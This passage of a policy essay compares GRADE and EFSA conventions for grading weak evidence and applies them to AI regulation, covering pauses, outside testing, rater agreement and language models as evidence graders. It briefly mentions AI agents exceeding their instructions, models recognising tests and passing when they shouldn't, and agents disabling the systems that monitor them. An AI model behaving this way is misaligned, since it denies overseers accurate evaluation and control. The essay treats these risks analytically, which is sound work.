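MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, uses a table from Gordon Guyatt to make such judgements explicit. The exception for life-threatening situations applies only if side effects are not prohibitive and the extra cost is small relative to the benefit. WHO used this exception when it strongly recommended the antiviral oseltamivir for patients with avian influenza. The evidence came largely from ordinary flu and was of very low certainty, but avian influenza often kills, no effective alternative existed, and the panel judged the cost "not high for treatment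 of sporadic cases".

The two versions of the list differ on possible catastrophic harm. Andrews and colleagues describe an intervention with modest and fairly certain benefits, while Guyatt's table allows benefits of any size and any certainty. The difference hardly affects the testosterone case, but it matters a great deal for AI, whose benefits may be very large.

### How often panels follow the rule

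*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) covers guidelines from two American heart associations and a society of cancer doctors. *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (Alexander, Brito and colleagues) covers WHO guidelines approved between 2007 and 2012. Agoritsas, Merglen and colleagues (2017) examined UpToDate, and *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* covers eight Irish national guidelines.

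| Guidelines | Discordant recommendations assessed | Number that fit one of the five situations |
|---|---|---|
| US heart | 232 | 26 (11%) |
| WHO | 160 | 25 (16%) |
| US cancer | 122 | 40 (33%) |
| UpToDate | 349 | 204 (58%) |
| Irish national | 78 | 55 (71%) |

The Irish guidelines contained 151 strong recommendations, of which 96 were discordant. The researchers left out the 18 for which the guideline writers had found no studies, and matched 55 of the other 78 to one of the five situations. They report this share as 73.7%, but it is about 71%. No Irish guideline had itself cited any of the five situations. The researchers most often chose the life-threatening situation, and several of the guidelines did concern emergencies. Still, a justification that someone else finds later is weaker than one the panel gave at the time.

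A recommendation that fits none of the five isn't always a bad one. Alexander and colleagues found that 29 of WHO's 160 were good practice statements, which are advice too obvious to need grading. For another 33, the panel had rated the evidence too low. Another 73, or 46%, should have been conditional. In UpToDate, the same was true of 60 out of 349, or 17%. Agoritsas and colleagues note that UpToDate trains its editors intensively in GRADE, which may explain part of the difference.

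Yao and colleagues did not separate these groups, so their low percentages probably exaggerate the problem. For example, they count as inappropriate a recommendation that doctors calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve operation and discuss them with the patient, though hardly any doctor would recommend the opposite.

More worryingly, they found that most of the discordant recommendations favoured intervening (208 of the 232 on the heart and 94 of the 122 on cancer). Yet three of GRADE's five exceptions lead to recommendations against an intervention, and a fourth favours the gentler of two treatments. Many of the panels apparently used strong language because they believed in a treatment, not because an exception applied.

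Panels were also more likely to make strong recommendations on low quality evidence when they relied openly on expert consensus. Among the heart recommendations with such evidence, 58% of those labelled "consensus based" were strong, compared with 38% of those labelled "evidence based". A panel on AI hazards would rely on consensus for most of its work, so it should expect the same temptation.

Interviews with WHO panellists suggest why they make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence. *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) reports that some panellists saw little value in conditional recommendations or feared that governments would ignore them. Others mentioned politics, or were sure that a treatment worked although they had formally rated the evidence as low-certainty. In *Clinical practice and public health guidelines*, Alexander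 (2015) also interviewed the methodologists who advised the panels. They described resistance to GRADE's rules and blamed some discordant recommendations on financial and other conflicts of interest.

Panels have reason to fear that conditional recommendations will be ignored, since governments have adopted WHO's strong recommendations more often. But a panel that calls its advice strong in order to be heard misleads readers about how many informed people would agree with that advice. If it does so often, officials will also be unable to recognise cases where weak evidence does justify firm action, such as when WHO advised against two covid-19 antibodies after the omicron variant appeared.

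### EFSA and the precautionary principle

EFSA's rules, set out by Benford and colleagues, leave the choice of action to decision-makers, so its experts don't face this temptation in the same form. An EFSA-style panel that gave the agent-failure claim a probability of 10–33% would not go on to recommend that firms limit their agents' spending.

Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, sets out the precautionary principle. When an assessment of the available information identifies possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, the EU may adopt provisional measures while it waits for better information. The measures must be proportionate and must restrict trade no more than is necessary for the level of protection the EU has chosen. The EU must review them within a reasonable time.

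Article 7 is easier to invoke than GRADE's exceptions because it requires only a possibility of harm. However, it requires measures to be reviewed later, whereas a GRADE panel can make a strong recommendation without setting a date to reconsider it. Article 7 also does not oblige anyone to act, so two governments could read the same assessment and respond differently because they had chosen different levels of protection.

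The WHO interviews support EFSA's division of labour, since experts who can't recommend anything have less reason to exaggerate. The drawback is that a minister who receives only a probability may base a decision on values that nobody records, whereas GRADE panels are expected to publish the values behind a recommendation so that readers can see where they disagree.

### Three proposals for AI

GRADE's exceptions can be applied to AI policy, but only with care to distinguish certainty that AI is dangerous from certainty that a policy would reduce the danger. Someone could be convinced of the catastrophe claim and still doubt that a pause in one country would help, because developers elsewhere might carry on.

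Current proposals differ widely in how much they would restrict AI development. Amodei's November 2026 outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block risky training and impose the waiting periods described earlier, but Amodei opposes a general pause. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further but has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

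The table compares three kinds of proposal with the exceptions. The judgements in it are illustrative, since no GRADE panel has made them.

| Proposal | Closest exception | Conditions it seems to meet | Condition in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | Life-threatening situation | The benefit is uncertain and the cost is small | Whether the danger is present now |
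| Outsiders must test a model before release | Benefits known to be equal, one option possibly more harmful | Customers get much the same model either way, and an untested one may do more harm | Whether testing is quick and cheap |
| Companies must pause the training of more capable models | Possible catastrophic harm | Weak evidence suggests that an extreme harm is possible | Whether the forgone benefits are modest |

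**Incident reporting** comes closest to passing, because little would be lost if it prevented nothing. Companies would have wasted some staff time, provided that the reports stayed confidential enough not to help attackers. The medical case for acting on weak evidence is harder to apply, since a patient with advanced blastomycosis is certainly in danger, whereas experts disagree about whether AI threatens many lives. The general principle of recording serious failures could even count as a good practice statement. The details, such as how large a loss must be before a company has to report it, are more open to argument and would probably deserve a conditional recommendation.

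Outside testing resembles the choice among blood pressure drugs. Customers receive nearly the same model with or without it, so a panel might strongly recommend against releasing models that outsiders haven't tested. This reasoning holds only if testing takes weeks rather than many months. Testers also need access to a valuable system that someone might steal, and a model that detects that it is being tested may pass when it shouldn't.

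David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). This is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually to the disadvantage of smaller companies. If Sacks is right, outside testing would deprive customers of cheaper models that small companies could no longer afford to sell, a harm that the comparison with blood pressure drugs leaves out. The concern is reasonable, since Amodei runs one of the largest AI companies, and the WHO methodologists saw how conflicts of interest can distort advice. But a conflict of interest doesn't show that a proposal is wrong. A panel could address much of the problem by exempting small developers whose models are much less capable than the leading ones.

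**A general pause** is the hardest case, because two exceptions apply to it and support opposite recommendations, even if both sides accept the same evidence. Supporters can treat further training as the intervention and argue that the panel should recommend strongly against it because it might cause a catastrophe. Opponents can treat the pause as the intervention and argue that the panel should recommend strongly against it because, as with whole-body scans, its benefit is uncertain and its cost is certain.

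The main difference between them is the value of what a pause would give up. Suppose a one-year pause lowers the probability of the catastrophe claim by 0.1 percentage points, preventing about 80,000 deaths on average. If AI would otherwise have brought forward treatments that saved 200,000 lives that year, more people would die with the pause than without it. If the pause lowered the probability by a full percentage point, it would prevent about 800,000 deaths and be well worth the loss of those treatments. No current evidence can distinguish between these two cases. Someone who thinks the loss of future generations matters more than the deaths themselves would favour the pause even for a much smaller reduction in probability.

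The regret test doesn't settle the matter either. If a pause turned out to be unnecessary, people whose relatives had died waiting for a treatment would regret it a great deal. But they might never learn that it was unnecessary, because a decade without a catastrophe would look the same whether the pause had prevented one or there had been nothing to prevent. By contrast, doctors learned from a trial that they had been wrong to think hormone therapy benefited the heart.

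A general pause therefore seems to merit at most a conditional recommendation under GRADE's definition, since well-informed people disagree about it. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that conditional recommendations suit medicine because each patient can choose differently, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe. Opponents can answer that the same is true of a pause. Andrews and colleagues allow panels to take the perspective of a whole society instead of individual patients if they say so openly. The panel must still decide how much a society should give up for safety, a question an EFSA panel would have passed to the minister.

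Narrower restrictions are easier to justify on low-certainty evidence. The panel that advised against testosterone limited its advice to men with prostate cancer and men whose examinations or blood tests suggested it, using a specific level of a protein as the threshold. Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training is similarly narrow, as is the ban on AI that builds better AI, which Casar called a priority in November. Each would give up fewer benefits than a general pause. But regulators would need a measurement that, like the blood test, identifies the danger in advance, and a poor one could block harmless training runs while missing dangerous ones. In the title of its article, Reason similarly objects that the Sanders bill's definitions would cover systems already in use.

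Applied to AI, the reasoning of Article 7 would also favour a temporary and narrow measure, because the law requires measures to be provisional. A pause of fixed length, with a review date and a list of the evidence that would end it, would meet that requirement, but a permanent ban would not, even if the case for it were strong on other grounds.

GRADE also lets panels recommend a promising intervention "only in research". Andrews and colleagues set three conditions: there is too little evidence to recommend ordinary use, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and the research is worth its cost. The panel can add a strong recommendation against use outside research. This option would suit the hazard in the agent-failure claim. A regulator could let a few banks give agents control over large sums in closely monitored trials, with losses capped, and keep such agents out of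 ordinary business until the results were available. The option would not suit the catastrophe claim, because if training a more capable model is itself dangerous, a trial would expose everyone to that danger.

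## Checking whether assessors agree and whether their ratings hold up

If one panel rates the evidence for an AI hazard "low" and another rates the same evidence "very low", the rating depends partly on who made it. Researchers have tested GRADE for this by giving the same studies to different assessors. They have also checked whether estimates with high ratings change less than others when new studies arrive. Probabilities allow a stricter check, because some of them can eventually be compared with whether the events happened.

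### Two measures of agreement

Suppose two assessors rate four bodies of evidence.

| Body of evidence | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High |
| 2 | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | Low | Moderate |
| 4 | Very low | Very low |

They agree on two of the four, or 50%. Each used every rating once, so they would have agreed 25% of the time on average if they had assigned ratings at random. Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (50 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

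In this simple form, kappa treats a split between "moderate" and "low" as seriously as one between "high" and "very low". The intraclass correlation turns the ratings into numbers, here from 4 down to 1, and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the bodies of evidence rather than from the assessors. These two assessors never differ by more than one level, so their intraclass correlation is about 0.85. Agreement on the same eight ratings is poor by kappa but excellent by intraclass correlation, so comparing a kappa from one study with an intraclass correlation from another is unreliable.

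### How well GRADE assessors agree

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of reviewers rate the evidence in three of their own research centre's reviews. The four reviewers had years of experience with systematic reviews and had read the GRADE guidance, but had no formal GRADE training. They made 111 assessments. The table gives kappas, except where a reviewer gave the same answer every time. Kappa is useless in those cases, so the table gives percentage agreement instead.

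| What they judged | Bronchiolitis in children | Shoulder tendon tears | Pain after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Reviewers agreed poorly on precision in all three reviews. To rate it, they needed a threshold for an important effect but often had none, and they had no confidence interval when the studies hadn't been pooled. Risk of bias was hardest to rate for non-randomised studies. Reviewers also disagreed about the bottom of the scale, since some gave "low" to any question with at least one study and kept "very low" for questions with none. An AI panel should agree on what these two ratings mean before it starts, because much of its evidence will be near the bottom of the scale.

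The results are better in Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group did two training exercises, then rated 16 outcomes, first by impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. The students did almost as well as the system's designers, so a shared method seems to matter more than long experience with it.

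It is less clear whether it helps for two assessors to discuss their ratings and agree on one. Mustafa and colleagues found that this didn't improve reliability, but adding more independent raters did. With four raters, reliability reached 0.84 among the students and 0.79 among the members. In Wu, Chung and colleagues' *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, trained raters assessed 100 Cochrane reviews. The intraclass correlation for GRADE was 0.38 between individuals and 0.52 between pairs who had each reached a consensus, but the margins of error overlap. A panel with four assessors should probably have them all rate separately before discussing their ratings.

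Several things besides skill could explain the spread in these figures. Training is one, although Wu's raters were trained too. The choice of material also matters, because an intraclass correlation falls when the bodies of evidence are much alike. Wu's raters put 77% of the reviews at low or very low, which left little real variation for them to agree on. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, sought about 40 sets of studies at each level, and their 13 professional reviewers reached 0.56. Raters also make avoidable mistakes. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* describes people who rely too heavily on one statistic for how much results vary, or who forget to check whether the trials were large enough.

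Assessors agree less when the evidence is complicated. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, compared GRADE with CINeMA, a rival system for reviews that compare many treatments at once. Thirteen assessors, in four groups, used both systems. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement across four outcomes ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 with GRADE and from 0.02 to 0.73 with CINeMA, whose lowest figure was for the largest and most complex set of treatments. The two systems gave matching results for the simplest set but agreed only moderately (0.42) for the most complex one. The median time to assess one set with GRADE ranged from about two and a half to eight hours.

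Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues designed CHIMERAS to improve on GRADE, and its raters agreed more than GRADE's did, with agreement of 0.54 between individuals and 0.78 between pairs. But they rated 54% of the 100 reviews high or very high, while the GRADE raters rated only 11% high. At least one of the two groups therefore agreed on the wrong rating for many of those reviews.

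### Why disagreement about directness matters most for AI

Hartling's 100% figures for directness are less reassuring than they look, because her reviewers asked only whether an outcome was a surrogate and whether studies had compared the treatments head to head. They left out whether the patients studied resembled those in question, because the official guidance conflicted on whether that belonged in the rating.

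Meader, King and colleagues (2014) tested whether assessors agree in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*. Seven reviewers used the checklist on 29 pooled analyses of randomised trials, with two reviewers for each analysis.

| Question about directness | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Is the outcome the real one and not a surrogate? | 1 |
| Did studies compare the treatments directly? | 1 |
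| Did studies follow people for long enough? | 0.47 |
| Do the populations match the one in question? | Below chance |
| Do the interventions match the one in question? | Below chance |

The below-chance agreement may partly be an artifact of kappa. Suppose each reviewer had answered "no" for just one of the 29 analyses, and they had picked different ones. They would have agreed on 27 of 29, or 93%, but kappa would be slightly negative, because two people who say "yes" that often would agree about 93% of the time by chance. Meader and colleagues also suspect that the target populations weren't clear enough, and the reviewers couldn't discuss them.

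Even on this kinder reading, the result is a concern for grading evidence about AI. Medical reviewers can often answer "yes" because trials usually enrol patients similar to those who will get the drug. Nearly every study of AI concerns an older model or a different scaffold, so assessors will have to make the hard judgement nearly every time, and nobody has shown that they agree when they make it. For the agent-failure claim, one assessor could take off one level because the tests used last year's agents, and another could take off two, without either breaking a rule.

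Clearer rules could help assessors agree. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared how people and language models answered a checklist for judging studies, and used their disagreements to find ambiguous items. Agreement rose after the researchers rewrote those items. A panel assessing AI hazards could likewise write down its rules in advance, such as how many levels to lower a rating when the developer has replaced the tested model, and try them on a few studies before rating the rest.

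### Language models as raters

Rating evidence is slow, so researchers have tried using language models, which are faster, as assessors. The most thorough test is *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026), in which a system of AI agents rated evidence from eye-care guidelines by NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, and a specialist checked the points on which the agents disagreed. The system's certainty ratings matched NICE's 86% of the time, compared with 69% for a single model, GPT-4.1, without the specialist. The model tended to miss what a paper had left out. For example, it rated a trial as having hidden its treatment assignments properly because the envelopes were described as "sealed", whereas the experts noticed that other details were missing.

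GUIDE was also used in a real update of a cataract guideline. Its two rating agents differed on only six of 291 ratings across GRADE's domains, and all six were about indirectness. They never differed on imprecision or inconsistency, which depend mostly on numbers. Indirectness, the domain that matters most for AI evidence, was therefore also where the software most needed human input.

Results from other tests vary widely. A semi-automated tool in *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) matched human ratings for 63% of 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44, no worse than Hartling's best pair. Four language models in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* did worse on the narrower task of judging bias in single trials, with kappas against human ratings of 0.27 to 0.39 on an older checklist and 0.06 to 0.13 on its more demanding replacement.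 In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, most models' scores for strength of evidence were within one level of the experts' on a five-level scale, though GPT-5 was slightly stricter and Google's Gemini 2.5 models slightly more lenient.

The worst result comes from Tayebi Arasteh (2026), *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. Models asked to grade the evidence behind medical claims were right about 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades. This was a poor test of a GRADE rater, because the models saw only one sentence stating each claim and none of the studies behind it, and most of the "correct" grades came from an automatic ranking of single trials. The result is still a good reason not to ask a chatbot how strong the evidence for a claim is without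 giving it the evidence.

Most of the models in these tests were old when the results appeared, so today's models would probably do better. Guyatt (2026), one of GRADE's founders, wrote in January that no AI tool for this work was yet trustworthy, cheap and easy enough for widespread use. The GRADE working group is nonetheless building its own tool, GRADErater. It follows written decision rules under human oversight, and the group plans to add generative AI later (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*). A panel on AI hazards has an extra reason for care, because the company that sells the model doing the rating may have an interest in the result.

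### Agreement on probabilities

One could test EFSA-style probabilities in much the same way, by giving the same question and evidence to two panels that don't confer. Comparing experts within one panel isn't enough, because EFSA's groups talk until they agree on a range, and the published range doesn't show what a different group would have said.

The bisphenol A dispute gives some idea of how widely two expert bodies can disagree, though their dispute was about a safe dose rather than a probability. SaferAI's comparison of human and simulated experts on ransomware is a closer parallel, and those two groups also disagreed widely.

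A test of whether panels agree should record how wide their ranges are as well as whether they overlap, since a panel that answers 1–90% will overlap with nearly every other panel. For rare events, the test should compare probabilities by their ratio, because 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart but differ a hundredfold.

### Whether GRADE ratings predict what later studies find

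Agreement between assessors is worth little if their ratings are uninformative. Researchers can rarely observe a treatment's true effect, so Gartlehner and colleagues tested whether estimates remained stable as new trials were added. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight trials. From these they made 160 smaller sets by pooling only the earliest trials, such as the first four or six, and had reviewers grade those sets without knowing the final results. They counted an estimate as stable if it stayed close to the final one in size and didn't gain or lose statistical significance.

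In an earlier survey, 208 people who produce or use reviews had said how often they expected estimates at each grade to stay stable.

| Grade | Expected to stay stable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 86% | 71–76%, depending on the definition |
| Moderate | Between 60% and 86% | About as expected |
| Low | At most 60% | More than expected |
| Very low | At most 33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

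So the grades differed less than people thought. Gartlehner and colleagues also tested how well the grades predict which estimates will remain stable. In a randomly drawn pair of one stable and one unstable estimate, the stable one had the better grade 56–58% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%.

The design probably makes estimates with low grades look more reliable than they are. Every set came from a question on which the evidence eventually became good, so the sample excluded questions where it stayed poor. The final estimates also included the early trials, which makes the early and final estimates more similar. This overlap makes the result for high grades more disappointing, because those sets presumably shared the most trials with the final estimate.

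*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) examined actual updates of Cochrane reviews between 2016 and 2021. It found high-certainty evidence to be stable, but concluded that evidence rated moderate, low or very low may be equally prone to change. If that is right, a minister shouldn't read much into whether the evidence for an AI hazard is rated "low" or "very low".

In fairness to GRADE, its ratings now concern whether an effect passes a threshold, and no longer whether the estimate will stay stable. For example, the persuasion claim would still be true if the AI's lead over debaters in the persuasion trials fell from 4.6 points to 2.

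Ratings of AI evidence are also hard to check because new studies usually test new models. A different result for a successor, as in OpenAI's tests of whether models go beyond an authorised target, doesn't show that the older figure was wrong. To find out whether the ratings hold up, researchers would have to retest the old model, if the company still offers it.

### Scoring probabilities against events

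A probability can be scored once the outcome is known. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

EFSA's ranges also allow a simpler check, which is whether 90–95% of the conclusions its experts called "very likely" turn out to be true. The check needs many conclusions. Suppose 40 have been settled and only 34 (85%) were true. Experts whose "very likely" conclusions are true 92.5% of the time in the long run would still get 34 or fewer right about 8% of the time by chance.

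Finding conclusions that have since proved right or wrong is the harder part. EFSA requires only that someone could determine the answer in principle, so many of its questions will never have a known answer. Many of its probabilities also depend on stated conditions. The gelatine opinion's 99–100% probability was conditional on present manufacturing practices, so a new case of BSE wouldn't count against it if those practices changed. A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a panel warns that a plant pest will probably arrive, border inspectors may look harder and keep it out.

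The agent-failure claim has a deadline, so in principle someone could score it in January 2028. Suppose one panel had said 10% and another 33%, and no such loss had come to light. That result would favour the first panel by a factor of only about 1.3, because the first had given it a 90% chance and the second 67%, even though their scores of 0.01 and 0.11 look far apart. The scores might also have to change later, because the claim counts losses that nobody has discovered yet.

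The catastrophe claim is almost impossible to score because there is only one such claim. If experts gave a probability of 1% to each of many separate disasters and none of them happened, it would take about 300 such forecasts before the lack of disasters would suggest, by the usual 5% standard, that 1% was too high.

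## Grading the same three AI claims under both conventions

The persuasion, agent-failure and catastrophe claims have very different amounts of direct evidence behind them, so they are a good test of how well each convention works when evidence is scarce. The table gives results for all three. The persuasion claim keeps its GRADE rating from the trials. The other two ratings are illustrative because GRADE has no procedure for a single event with a deadline. All the probabilities are also illustrative. There seems to be no published estimate for either dated claim as worded. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely.

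| | Persuasion claim | Agent-failure claim | Catastrophe claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE rating | Moderate | Very low | Very low |
| Reasons for the rating | Randomised trials start at high. They lose one level for indirectness, mainly because people typed instead of talking | Tests without a comparison group start at low. They lose at least one level for indirectness, because they involve older agents, simulated work and no real money | No study has observed anything like the outcome. The nearest evidence starts at low and loses at least one level, because it concerns weaker systems and far smaller harms |
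| EFSA probability | 90–95% (very likely) | 10–33% (unlikely) | 0.01–20% |
| Assumption behind the probability | The AI would keep its lead in spoken conversation | Agents behave in use as they did in tests | No military AI system causes such deaths |
| Unquantified uncertainty | How an AI's voice compares with a skilled persuader face to face | How agents' behaviour changes when they recognise a test | What armed forces do with AI, since much of it is secret |

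The two results for the persuasion claim agree fairly well, but they treat the lack of spoken trials differently. GRADE lowers the certainty rating by one level because of it, while the EFSA statement handles it as an assumption and keeps the probability at 90–95%. A minister who remembered only the probability would therefore think the case stronger than one who remembered only "moderate". A panel able to judge how much speech matters could instead widen the range, perhaps to 75–95%.

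The assumption about military AI excludes much more, including the false missile warning discussed earlier. A minister would need separate advice on that from people with access to military secrets. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has a similar gap, because the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters.

### What each result leaves out

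A minister can see from the GRADE ratings that good trials of persuasion exist and that a trial with spoken conversation would improve on them. But the agent-failure and catastrophe claims get the same rating. Most other claims about future AI would probably get it too, because the evidence nearly always concerns older systems.

Suppose a panel also rated two variants of the agent-failure claim, one about a loss above $1 million and one about a loss above $10 billion. The evidence for both would be the same tests of the same older agents, so the panel would probably rate both "very low". But the first must be at least as probable as the second, since any loss above $10 billion is also above $1 million. The ratings may be right, because the evidence is poor in both cases, but they don't help a minister decide which loss to prepare for.

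An EFSA range does help with that decision. At a probability of 10–33%, the expected loss from an incident of this size is at least $10–33 million, which a government could compare with the cost of limiting agents' powers. For the catastrophe claim, the expected toll is between 8,000 and 16 million deaths, which is too wide to determine how much to spend.

A probability range doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A panel with ten years of insurers' records of losses caused by AI agents and a panel with only laboratory tests could both arrive at 10–33%. One surprising incident should barely change the first panel's estimate for the following year, but it might double the second's. Panels should therefore give the main reasons for their estimate right beside the range.

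### A GRADE rating for each input

An assessment can provide both kinds of information by rating the evidence for each step of an argument with GRADE, then giving an EFSA probability for the conclusion. The steps and illustrative ratings for the agent-failure claim might look like this.

| Step needed for a $100 million loss | Main evidence | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on sale sometimes exceed their instructions | Tests before and after release | Moderate |
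| Some of these agents can move or destroy more than $100 million without a person's approval | Scattered accounts from companies | Very low |
| The firm's other checks fail to stop the loss | Past software failures, such as Knight Capital's | Low |

Under the weakest-input rule, the conclusion would be rated very low certainty. The combined report gives a probability of 10–33% instead of that overall rating. A minister can then see both how probable the experts think the loss is and which step they know least about.

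The panel has already widened its probability range because it knows so little about what agents can do. A reader who sees "very low" certainty next to "10–33%" may still discount the warning for the same weak evidence, so the report should explain that the range already allows for the certainty ratings.

A climate scientist might object that this merely rebuilds the IPCC's two scales, and for the persuasion claim that is largely right. The trials are that claim's only important input, so the report would read "moderate certainty, 90–95%", which is very close to an IPCC finding with a confidence level and a likelihood.

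The difference is large for the other two claims, on agent failure and catastrophe. IPCC authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and Lacombe and colleagues note that final reports largely exclude statements with "very low confidence". If AI assessors followed this practice, neither claim would get a likelihood, and both might be left out. The combined design keeps both claims and gives each a probability. It also applies the ratings to separate steps, whereas an IPCC confidence level covers the whole finding.

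Agreement among experts raises an IPCC confidence level but not a GRADE rating, which depends on whether the studies agree. GRADE's approach is better for claims about AI, because experts who have all read the same few papers may agree without having much evidence. Under the combined design, disagreement among experts would widen the EFSA range rather than change the GRADE rating.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design in AI research. It recommends giving a range of probabilities, such as 25–50%, and judging whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. The paper applies this approach to an AI system that screens job applications. A common legal test treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The paper shows that a system can average a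 ratio of 85% and still have a substantial risk of failing the test, because its results vary. In one illustration, greater variability raised the probability of an unfair outcome by more than 60%.

They also reviewed earlier studies of hiring tools. Only one of 21 common fairness measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and researchers reported results without an estimate of variability 75% of the time. Wilson and colleagues propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to fix this, but they have not yet tested whether it helps readers. They give the whole estimate one knowledge rating, so their design is closer to the IPCC's than one that rates each input separately.

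### A probability with a list of what would change it

A panel could state which findings would change its probability, and by how much, instead of rating the evidence. Suppose its best estimate for the agent-failure claim is 20%, and it thinks a survey of banks is equally likely to find loose or tight limits on agents. If finding loose limits would raise the estimate to 35%, finding tight limits must lower it to 5%, because the two figures must average to the current 20%. A panel that lists only findings that would raise its estimate, or only findings that would lower it, has made a mistake.

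Readers can use such a list to judge how thin the evidence is, without needing a separate scale. If one survey could move an estimate from 20% to 35%, the estimate rests on little evidence. An estimate based on ten years of insurance records would move much less.

The list should be specific about test results, because their value depends on the question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in 2026, argues that safety tests are informative and that researchers should ask which propositions they establish. In one of its examples, with 520 test prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. An agent that misbehaved in 1% of independent tests would pass 520 in a row only about 0.5% of the time, while one that misbehaved once in 10,000 tests would pass all 520 about 95% of the time. A clean result is therefore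 good evidence against a 1% rate but almost none against a rate of 1 in 10,000, at which an agent would still misbehave about 100 times in a million tasks.

For the catastrophe claim, this design can at least clarify a disagreement. One expert might raise their estimate from 0.01% to 5% if agents outside the laboratory began disabling the systems meant to monitor them. Another might start at 20% and stay there, having already expected this. The minister would learn that the two experts disagree about what happens after an agent escapes monitoring, which is a narrower question than whether AI will kill 80 million people.

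### Default margins when experts can't agree

If a panel can't agree on a useful probability, a regulator can apply a fixed margin until better evidence arrives. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss standard risk tiers for advanced AI. They favoured tiers defined by numbers, with systematic qualitative modelling where numbers don't work. A fixed margin would be a third option because it doesn't require a full model of the harm.

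One default could correct for the age of a test. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they roughly triple in six months. A regulator could therefore assume that the agents now on sale can handle tasks three times as long as those in a six-month-old test, unless the developer supplies a newer one. This correction resembles the factor that toxicologists apply when they have only a short animal study. It covers only ability, so it wouldn't show whether newer agents are more inclined to exceed their instructions.

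*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) includes adequate safety margins among its criteria for judging companies' plans. Whether a margin is adequate depends partly on how much risk people will accept, so assessors shouldn't choose it alone. Benford and colleagues describe EFSA's standard procedures as accepted by both assessors and decision-makers as an appropriate basis for decisions. An AI regulator would need the same agreement between assessors and decision-makers. It would also have to admit that a default settles what to do for now without reducing uncertainty about the probability of the catastrophe claim.

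### Attempts to grade evidence about AI

No AI body appears to have adopted EFSA's scale. GRADE has had slightly more use. Mai and colleagues adapted it for their review of routing methods, and health researchers have used it to rate studies of chatbots in mental health care.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites GRADE as an example of other fields' mature processes for judging evidence, but its own proposal follows the IPCC. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, help scientists reach agreement through discussion, and it points to the IPCC's use of standard terms tied to likelihood scales when agreement fails. The paper also describes GRADE as a way to determine which evidence is eligible for use in policy. That description could mislead AI officials, because Guyatt and colleagues prefer even very low certainty evidence to none.

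The largest international reviews have mostly described uncertainty in words. The United Nations panel lists areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, but doesn't assign them ratings or probabilities. For example, it calls the extent of the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons "poorly understood". The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, which would be a good place to try one of these conventions.

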